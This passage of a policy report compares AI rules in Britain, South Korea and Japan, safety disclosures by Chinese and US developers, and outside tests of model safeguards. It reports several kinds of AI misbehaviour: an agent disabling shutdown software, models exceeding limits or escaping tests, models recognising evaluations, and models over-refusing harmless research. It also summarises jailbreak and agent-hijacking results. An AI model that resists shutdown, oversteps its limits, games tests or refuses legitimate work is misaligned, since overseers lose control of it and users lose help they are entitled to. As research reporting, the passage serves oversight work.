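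### Enforcement stages in the three countries

| Country | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Below stage one: voluntary tests only | Below stage one: voluntary tests only | Below stage one: committees have called for a law, but none exists |
| South Korea | Below stage one: Act passed but not in force | Below stage one: Act due to apply on 22 January | Stage two: duties apply and the ministry has powers, but investigations and fines are suspended |
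| Japan | Below stage one: no AI law | Stage one: companies must cooperate with the government | Stage one: the government can advise and name companies but not compel them |

South Korea's position is weaker than the EU's, although both are at stage two. The European Commission has already questioned named developers, while the Korean ministry has promised not to start most of that work before 2027. Japan, at stage one, also has weaker rules than Europe had at that stage in 2025, because Japan's general duty to cooperate requires much less of a developer than Europe's duty to assess and reduce risks.

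### What each country can do about a foreign model already in use

*Guardrails for growth* notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and do so outside Britain's jurisdiction. South Korea and Japan face the same problem. Suppose a foreign company's chatbot has two million daily users in each of the three countries, and researchers discover that it gives effective help with attacks on power grids.

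AISI could test the chatbot without the company's permission, since anyone can use it, and then warn the public. AISI could not order the company to fix or withdraw the chatbot. Another British regulator might intervene if the company had also broken, for example, data protection law, but the danger to power grids would not by itself give that regulator grounds to act.

South Korea could do more. The company would have enough users to need a local representative, whom the ministry could contact, and the ministry could order the company to suspend the service. If the company refused, the fine would be trivial for most large developers, and the ministry has suspended that fine. Older laws may be quicker to use. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025, almost a year before the AI Basic Act took effect.

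Japan's government could advise the company to correct the fault and publish its name if it did not. That might persuade a company with many Japanese business customers, but one that earned little in Japan could ignore it.

None of the three governments could recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. South Korea could still apply its Act to a Korean company that built a service on such a model, because the Act covers any business in the AI industry.

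## What developers publish about safety and whether they act on it

Officials and customers can rarely inspect a foreign AI company, so they have to judge its models largely by what it publishes. These publications are mainly system cards for individual models and company-wide safety frameworks. Outsiders can check whether these documents exist and sometimes whether the company has kept the promises in them.

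### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a review of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express lists the companies as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The review covered 741 product models and 116 research models, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). SemiAnalysis searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results on each model.

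SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if it gave a specific result for a named model. The result could be a figure or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe did not count. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it evaluates safety, attacks its own models in tests and manages risks internally, but readers cannot match those statements to a result for any one model.

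| Finding | Releases | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|
| Published result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine early results are part of the 31. A customer adopting a model on its release day could have read a safety result first for about one release in 95.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This is stronger evidence than the 3.6% figure because it concerns the most capable models and the most serious dangers, and because it doesn't depend on how many minor versions a company releases.

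### Limits of the SemiAnalysis review

The review measures what companies publish, so a company that tests thoroughly but keeps the results private looks the same as one that does no tests. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* mentions an anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before releases but doesn't report doing so. Outsiders cannot verify this, and CAICT's test results help little because most are anonymous.

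SemiAnalysis counts each version of a model separately and does not apply the main model's safety results to the others, which lowers the percentage. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes safety results only for the largest, the review counts one disclosure in eight releases. This is reasonable for safety, since a smaller version may refuse fewer harmful requests, but it can make a company with many versions look more secretive than one with few. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, partly because they name and count versions differently.

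The total also combines nearly six years of releases, so it does not show whether companies have become more open. It gives an experimental model from 2021 the same weight as a frontier model from 2026.

The review's main limitation for comparing countries is that it includes no figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major releases, but the same method might find many gaps among their smaller models too. The 3.6% figure shows that Chinese companies seldom publish results for individual models, but not how far they are behind American companies.

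### What a detailed system card contains

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, includes the kind of information that most Chinese releases omit. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes OpenAI's biological tests, which included questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. In other tests, the model had to troubleshoot virology experiments and correct mistakes people make in real laboratories. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology and chemistry under its safety framework, and ran the final tests on the version it released.

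An outside biologist can use OpenAI's detailed card to examine whether the test questions were hard enough, and a customer can use it to check whether the tested version is the one on sale. But OpenAI chose the tests and reported its own results, so the card is not an independent audit.

American companies leave out important information as well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that none of the nine companies it graded had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it considered. These trials compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help. The index's reviewers also found almost no independent review of companies' safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that its employees had been using a model widely within the company before outside testers finished their work, so the tests came too late to prevent harm from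 that internal use.

### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index. For the Summer 2026 edition, staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven experts then graded the companies. Each expert graded only the areas within their expertise and could decide how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

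The table compares these grades with the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which used evidence up to 8 November 2025.

| Company | Home country | December 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score | Information sharing, summer 2026 | Safety framework by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | C | 2.28 | B- | Yes |
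| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C | 2.01 | B- | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D | D- | 0.88 | D | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | 0.87 | D | No |
| xAI | United States | D | F | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F | 0.47 | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | F | 0.33 | D- | No |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, but most of this gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without them, the American average falls to 0.99. xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which contradicts the claim in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* that every frontier company in China had worse safety and transparency practices than xAI. That claim may have been right when the essay appeared, since xAI still ranked fourth in the December 2025 index.

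Overall grades cover much more than disclosure. For example, reviewers lowered xAI's grade for current harms because its chatbot Grok reportedly produced sexualised images of minors, and they criticised Anthropic's military work. The information-sharing grades are more useful for judging what companies publish. Anthropic is the only company that publishes both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes a specification, xAI publishes some of its prompts, and the other six companies publish neither.

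Even these grades partly reflect opinions about policy. One indicator in this area is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could reject that proposal and still publish excellent test results.

The index may also be somewhat unfair to Chinese companies, because they are more used to following official rules and draft standards than to making public promises. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to help them allow for this. It also invited every company to fill in a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Companies that did not answer may have good internal practices, but they gave the reviewers less evidence of them.

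Between the two editions, Z.ai's and DeepSeek's grades fell and Alibaba Cloud's stayed the same. Among American companies, Meta's grade rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and the other two companies' grades stayed the same. The institute added two indicators and one reviewer, so a small change in a grade may not reflect a change in the company. Still, the grades provide no evidence that Chinese companies caught up in the first half of 2026.

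Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in October 2023, also covers how developers build their models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that DeepSeek explained how it obtained training data for V3, but did not specify which data it had collected from websites and which came from existing public datasets. Such information helps people investigate copyright or bias, but not whether the model would help someone attack a power grid, so a company's transparency score is a poor substitute for its safety results.

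### Who signed the Seoul commitments

Many of the safety frameworks go back to an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there:

- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
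- Canada: Cohere
- China: Zhipu, now called Z.ai
- France: Mistral

The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a model's risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The commitments were voluntary, and no authority could punish a company for ignoring them.

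All five American companies in the AI Safety Index signed the Seoul commitments and had published frameworks by June 2026. Z.ai and Mistral also signed but had still not published one 16 months after the deadline. Mistral has since promised to write a framework under the EU's Code of Practice, so the European Commission may receive documents the public has not seen. The index's reviewers found Mistral more dismissive of frontier risks than any other company they graded.

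Some developers outside the United States have kept this part of the promise. Naver published a safety framework in June 2024, and G42 published one in February 2025. But the Future of Life Institute has not graded any Korean or Gulf company, so it is hard to compare the quality of their practices with those of Anthropic or DeepSeek.

DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign in Seoul. In December 2024 they joined Baidu, Zhipu, Huawei and others in a Chinese pledge on AI safety, which proposed a system for testing models during development. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against taking this as proof that Chinese and foreign companies worry about the same dangers. Signing has had little visible effect on what these companies publish. By June 2026 neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had published a framework, and one of the index's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic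 and used only as a reference".

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that China's frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules and seldom as a research priority of their own. Chinese rules do not require them to publish tests for dangerous capabilities, so developers with this attitude have little reason to do so.

### How American companies weakened their promises to pause

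A safety framework is most useful when following it puts the developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

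A reasonable argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops, rivals with weaker safeguards may build the same dangerous models a few months later. The careful developer would also have less money for safety research and less influence over its industry.

Several companies now reason this way. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from pledges to pause. If four companies each agree to stop only when the others do, all four can keep their word without stopping. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", because other developers can point to it when they weaken their own rules.

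Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they would support a pause that applied to many companies. Such a pause would require developers in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The companies have not said what would start or end the pause, or who would decide, and none has promised to stop first. Their statements may help diplomats negotiate an agreement, but they do not replace the commitments the companies gave up.

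The frameworks also leave most decisions with company executives. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the index's reviewers could not identify a body at Google DeepMind that could stop a release without executive approval. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases. xAI sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities but has no procedure linking them to release decisions.

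### Models that American companies restricted or withheld

Companies can act cautiously even when their frameworks do not require it. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its framework. According to Axios, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. Other customers received a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

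The framework seems to have made a difference in this case, since OpenAI tested for a danger it had named in advance and then restricted access to the dangerous capability. But OpenAI also decided for itself that refusals and limited access were sufficient safeguards for releasing a model at its highest risk level. Outsiders can confirm that the restrictions exist, but would need much more information to judge whether they are adequate.

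On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had gone further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Shelving a new flagship model is expensive, so this is better evidence of restraint than a published promise.

It is less clear whether the framework caused the decision. After the Hugging Face attack and the state inquiries that followed, the company had legal and commercial reasons to avoid another incident. A framework that works only under such pressure would offer less protection at a developer that has not had a public accident.

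Anthropic also showed restraint by keeping Mythos from the public, though it then released a related model, Fable 5, with added safeguards in June 2026. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5's suspension, citing national security. Anthropic had judged its safeguards sufficient, so a company can follow its own plan and still take a risk that officials consider too high.

### Comparable decisions outside the United States

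DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, which sets conditions for publishing model weights, is the closest Chinese equivalent to these American frameworks. It came out after the AI Safety Index had stopped collecting evidence, so the index's finding that DeepSeek had no framework is out of date. As written, the policy's condition for releasing weights at the global frontier is stricter than many American frameworks, but the policy is too new to show whether DeepSeek follows it.

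Alibaba's turn toward closed models may also improve safety, but revenue seems to have been the main reason for it. Alibaba and Tencent took a clearer safety measure when they reduced some models' offensive cyber abilities.

No Chinese, French, Korean or Gulf developer appears to have publicly cancelled a major release over safety the way OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. This is weak evidence that none has cancelled one, because a Chinese company could drop a model quietly after a warning from the regulator, and a company that had never announced a release date would have no reason to explain a delay. American companies get more credit for restraint partly because they announce their plans and journalists find out when those plans change.

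### Whether the disclosure gap is narrowing

Chinese developers still published far fewer safety test results than American ones in 2026. SemiAnalysis found that hardly any Chinese releases came with a safety result, while the leading American companies regularly describe tests for dangerous capabilities. California now requires large developers to publish summaries of such tests, which makes it harder for them to stop. Chinese companies do sometimes publish unfavourable results. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites technical papers in which DeepSeek reported that its model's jailbreak rate was up to three times that of comparable models. But that example doesn't suggest a general improvement, and the index's grades for Z.ai and DeepSeek have fallen.

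The gap between American and Chinese developers' safety commitments has narrowed somewhat, mainly because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened commitments that most Chinese developers had never made. DeepSeek's policy is a real improvement, but it comes from only one Chinese company, and DeepSeek has not yet held back a release because of it.

A better answer would require the SemiAnalysis count for both American and Chinese companies, by year, for only each company's most capable models. If the Chinese share rose while the American share stayed level, Chinese developers would be catching up. The gap would also narrow if the American share fell, but then customers in both countries would know less about the models they use.

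## How US and non-US models behave in safety tests and incidents

Outside testers can measure how a model behaves even when its developer publishes nothing about safety. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has published such tests of Chinese models since September 2025. Universities, companies and Chinese safety institutes have run their own, and their results sometimes differ from CAISI's.

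### DeepSeek's models in September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. In one test, it combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. NIST reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the DeepSeek models gave detailed answers to 95 to 100% of requests on subjects such as phishing and malware, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models.

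CAISI also tested agent hijacking. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to abandon the user's task and follow an attacker's instructions. In the simulated environment, some sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on users' login details. A company can't tell from the ratio alone how often an attack would succeed, because it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

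CAISI ran a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, according to TechRepublic, so the results may not apply to DeepSeek's own app. The American group included one open-weight model, gpt-oss, but NIST's summary gives a single figure for the whole group, so it does not show whether gpt-oss resisted jailbreaks as well as the closed models did.

### GLM-5.2 refuses blunt requests but helps with exploits

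The next detailed results on safeguards, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), were more favourable to a Chinese developer. Agents worked in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. Out of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, the testers used those that had worked best against each model in a preliminary round. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

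This result calls for some caution because a developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public. CAISI had learned from earlier experiments that red-teaming can find new weaknesses in systems that withstand known attacks, so for GLM-5.2 it also used software that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. These attacks took more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against the American closed models. This harder test covered only one malicious goal and one place to hide the instructions, so it is a narrow basis for ranking the models.

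CAISI then tested whether GLM-5.2 would help with cyberattacks. First, it made 30 clearly malicious requests. GLM-5.2 complied with few of them, and a jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. Second, CAISI set 10 tasks that required developing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Each task allowed up to 300 messages. CAISI counted how many the model sent before it refused or a filter stopped it, and the model never refused.

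The model seems to react more to an openly stated bad intention than to the work itself. That offers little protection, because a competent attacker has no reason to announce a crime. But refusing all such work would also be a mistake, because it would block security staff who write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. Hugging Face's staff had this problem with Claude after the July attack.

GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, not whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave wrong instructions would look as dangerous as one that gave correct ones.

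The American models had an advantage in these tests because CAISI ran them with the system-level safeguards that ordinary customers get, but ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without any. This comparison is realistic for a company choosing between Anthropic's service and its own copy of GLM-5.2, but it is a poor measure of which developer trained its model better. CAISI switched off the American filters when it measured capability, so it could probably repeat the safeguard tests without them.

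The biology results are also a minimum estimate of the risk from open-weight models, because CAISI did not test copies with the refusals removed.

### Kimi K3 and offensive cyber work

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked the model to develop exploits for flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and to attack a simulated company network. The model's safeguards did not prevent it from doing either.

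This matters more for K3 than for a weaker model, because K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation was easier to attack than most real targets because it had no human defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and deliberately included a route for the attacker. Still, a small company with poor security might not be much harder to attack.

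The result is weak evidence about whether American models have better safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities, so they did not test how often those models would refuse the same work for a customer.

UK AISI's part in the K3 assessment makes the findings easier to trust, because it does not share the US Commerce Department's interest in promoting American AI. It still faces some pressure because it depends on American developers for early access to their models.

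### What Chinese testers have found

Fangcun AI, a safety company in Beijing whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the evaluations examined whether an agent would go beyond a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. In one evaluation, Fangcun warned the agent that it was about to be shut down. The agent disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

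One sentence in the instructions can therefore prevent most of this behaviour. Without it, the model still behaves poorly, and a company setting up an agent may not think to add it. Instructions also did not always work. In a long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although Fangcun had told it not to interfere with that program.

Fangcun received no money, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek, but it benefits from demand for outside testing. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that a faster-growing industry needs more third-party organisations. Li also described the findings as problems common to large models rather than faults specific to DeepSeek. A test of one model cannot show whether he is right.

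*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a larger Chinese comparison led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, covers 22 models and 94 kinds of risk. The Claude models ranked safest, and the DeepSeek and GPT models matched them or came close. Jailbreaks made Meta's Llama models several times as likely to give harmful answers, and in some cases far more than that, but sometimes lowered Claude's rate. Since the institute ranked an American developer first, it is probably not just promoting Chinese companies.

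Tong and colleagues in Beijing place DeepSeek much closer to OpenAI than CAISI did. Both results could be correct, because the Beijing ranking covers a later DeepSeek model, V3.2, and combines many kinds of risk, whereas CAISI's 94% comes from a single test with openly malicious requests.

### Chinese models refuse more in a classroom test

One Chinese study seems to show the opposite of what CAISI found. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how suitable models are for teaching. Its safety questions included 250 requests that a model should refuse and 100 jailbreak-style prompts. The table gives the scores of the seven general-purpose models.

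| Model | Home country | Refused requests it should refuse | Score on jailbreak-style prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | China | 99.0% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 97.0% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 94.7% | 43.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | China | 61.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | 50.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | United States | 42.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 39.5% | 100% |

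GPT-5.4 refused the fewest direct requests but had a perfect score against the jailbreak-style prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused nearly all the direct requests it should have, but did worst against the jailbreak-style prompts. A school that looked only at direct refusals would choose DeepSeek V4 Pro, but pupils who tried to get round its refusals would probably succeed more often than with GPT-5.4.

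The choice of questions explains part of the Chinese models' lead. Some requests concerned dangers that most countries recognise, such as illegal activity or privacy violations. Others concerned state governance, core values, and ethnic and religious content, which Chinese rules restrict. Jiang and colleagues found that the gap between the two countries' models was 28.9 percentage points larger for the second group, but Chinese models also refused more of the requests in the first.

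China's filing standard requires models to refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions, and three of the four Chinese models came close to that rate or exceeded it. Their developers may well have trained them to meet the standard, although the study cannot prove this.

A Shanghai education authority funded ELBench, and several of its authors work at Chinese universities and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. ELBench describes its safety questions as reflecting one education-oriented set of rules. A school in Toronto might regard as censorship some of the refusals that a school in Shanghai might reasonably want.

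### Why refusal rates can mislead

China's filing standard checks whether a model also refuses legitimate questions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same problem in biology, using 47 sets of three research requests. The requests in each set describe the same kind of task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, but the target becomes more dangerous: first a harmless human protein, then one from a serious pathogen, and finally one linked to a toxin or a tightly controlled organism.

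The researchers put each request to 19 models five times. They subtracted each model's refusal rate for harmless targets from its refusal rate for the most dangerous ones. This difference divided by 100 is called Youden's J. A model that refuses both kinds equally often scores zero, no matter how often it refuses.

They also wrote 15 requests that every model should refuse, each with an explicitly harmful aim and no medical or protective purpose. The table shows some of the results.

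| Model | Refusals, harmless target | Refusals, most dangerous target | Difference (points) | Refusals, explicitly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 8.5 | 73.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 6.8% | 6.4 | 89.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 | 1.3% |
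| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model, but it treated a harmless human protein almost like a toxin. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh in total refusals but was the best at telling the protein from the toxin.

The difference is also an imperfect measure, because even the requests about the most dangerous targets had a legitimate research purpose, so a model that answered one was not necessarily unsafe. The explicitly harmful requests are a better test of minimum safeguards, and GLM-5 and Nemotron did much better on these than their low overall refusal rates suggest.

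Counting refusals also misses answers that express concern but then provide much of the help. Weidener and colleagues found this pattern in nine of the 18 frontier models when the target was dangerous. Refusal rates also depend on the wording of a model's standing instructions. Four alternative versions changed the rates by at most 6.7 points for two Claude models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon. Two laboratories using different instructions could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same copy of DeepSeek.

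The researchers work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, which sees refusals as an obstacle to automated biology research and so has a reason to draw attention to excessive caution. The code and the 141 main requests are public, so others can check the results.

### Separating country from openness

Weidener and colleagues found no clear difference between American and Asian models in how often they refused to help with harmless research. The study covered 11 American models and six Asian ones, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. But the results vary so much within each country that a national average would describe few of the models well.

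On explicitly harmful requests, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an American open-weight model, refused one of 75 attempts, the same number as DeepSeek V3.2 and the French Mistral Large 3. This suggests that openness explains the gap between Claude and DeepSeek V3.2 better than country of origin does, although comparing only those two models would make it look like a gap between the United States and China.

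Openness does not fully explain the differences in refusal rates, though. Kimi K2.6 refused all 75 attempts, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron refused 67. Two closed American models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Amazon Nova Pro, refused only about one in ten. The effort a developer puts into a particular model evidently matters too.

Filters around a model can also make its developer's training look better than it is. Anthropic's Claude models refused every explicitly harmful request, but the service's content filtering produced all of these refusals, so the test did not establish what the models would have done without it.

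Tests of agents raise the same problem. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on ordinary tasks that had become risky. For example, a user might ask an agent to turn off household devices when the refrigerator and security camera should stay on. When the agent could complete the task safely, leading models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases and general open-weight models in 12–22%. When it could not, the rates rose to 27–40% for leading models and 58–83% for open-weight models. The leading models usually suggested an alternative, while the open-weight models more often carried out the request.

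This comparison groups models by openness and general capability, not by country. The open-weight models may have done worse partly because they were less capable and did not understand the danger. That would be a different problem from weak safety training, and it might not occur in more capable models.

Which agent is weakest can also depend on who is attacking. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and PayPal. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro was the weakest against its own user, with 59.6% of attacks succeeding, while Google's agent software was the weakest against instructions planted by an outsider, at 55.7%. Anthropic's Claude Code was the most robust agent, but more than a quarter of attacks on it still succeeded.

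### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is in a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, measured it in 2026 with fictional scenarios, originally designed by Anthropic, that threaten a model's goals or its continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives these scores:

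- Claude 4.5 Opus: nearly 80%
- Kimi K2.6: 60%
- GLM-5.1: 39%
- DeepSeek V4 Pro: 17%

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models rose from almost no awareness of being tested to near American levels within a few months. Neo Research attributes the change to the models' greater general ability. If that is right, safety tests will become less reliable in both countries as models improve.

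A model may recognise that a test scenario is artificial and still act as it would in real use, so recognition alone does not prove cheating. The Next Web reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro recognised that its scenario was fictional but did not consistently act on this. Its low score may therefore reflect weaker reasoning more than greater honesty.

Evaluation awareness makes comparisons between countries harder because it may not affect all models equally. If Claude behaves well partly because it recognises the test, a comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro could exaggerate Claude's advantage. Fangcun had the same concern about its own results, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests, but might do so more often in normal use.

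### Incidents in 2026

The companies whose models did best in CAISI's tests also had serious accidents, including an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and three break-ins by Anthropic's. Agents from Meta and Google also reached real systems in 2026, and Kimi K3 left a test environment at UK AISI.

These events do not prove that CAISI's results were wrong, because CAISI mostly tested whether a model would help a malicious user or obey an outsider's hidden instructions. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself had told the models to hack as part of an evaluation, and they went beyond the systems they were supposed to attack. A model could make that mistake even if it refused every malicious user's request.

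The tests by Fangcun and by Shang and colleagues are more relevant to this danger because they check whether an agent respects limits while doing ordinary work. Shang and colleagues took cases that models had handled safely and changed one detail, so that nobody could review the action before it took effect. The models then acted unsafely in 52.3% of these cases. Companies remove a similar safeguard when they let agents work unattended for hours.

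The number of known incidents is a poor way to rank countries. A company that runs many powerful agents is more likely to have accidents, and one that monitors them closely will find more of its accidents. Official inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic also reveal cases that might stay private elsewhere. For a fair comparison, every developer would need to record incidents per million hours of agent use in the same way.

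### Which models have improved

Among Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 has made the clearest progress. CAISI tested it alongside DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and judged it probably more robust than both against hijacking, and possibly against jailbreaks. The comparison with DeepSeek R1-0528's 94% compliance rate in 2025 is less certain, because CAISI changed the requests and the jailbreaks. Still, GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious requests even with a jailbreak, which is much better protection than R1-0528 appeared to have.

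DeepSeek's progress is less even. Neo Research found that a three-year-old jailbreak still worked on V4 Pro, but not on Kimi K2.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max. According to Fangcun, the newer V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. Global Times reports that it also matched or came close to leading closed models in several areas. Fangcun's results deserve some weight, but it would be useful for CAISI to repeat its jailbreak and hijacking tests on V4.1 Flash.

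Safeguards against helping with cyberattacks have not improved similarly. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it appeared, and Kimi K3 then proved more capable in the same cyber tests, but neither model's safeguards stopped it from developing exploits. The gap in safeguards has therefore narrowed mainly for blunt requests and known hijacking attacks, where a developer can train a model on examples. It remains wide for sensitive biology questions, at least between GLM-5.2 and the American models with their filters on.

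American models have not improved in every respect either. On RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 refused all requests about the most dangerous targets and 33.3% of those about harmless ones. Its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6% of the requests about harmless targets, turning away far more legitimate research without catching any more of the dangerous requests.

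## Open-weight models: which safeguards and laws still apply after release

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai trained it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the refusals its developer trained into it, so an altered copy may behave much worse than the version tested. Any remaining protection depends on the companies that handle the model before it reaches the user, and on how much dangerous material the model learned during training.

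### From the developer to a private copy

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in two steps in the summer of 2026. At first, people could use the model only through Moonshot's own apps and API, according to the launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). The company later published the weights on Hugging Face, The Decoder reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Cloud companies can now run K3 for their customers, software companies can build products on it, and anyone with enough hardware can run a private copy.

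| Stage | Safeguards that remain | Who can still act | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before publication | All | The developer can delay the release, retrain the model or keep the weights | SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, if the model passes their thresholds |
| Download site | Trained refusals, and gaps in what the model knows | The site can delete the files, but cannot recall copies | No frontier safety duty just for hosting another company's model |
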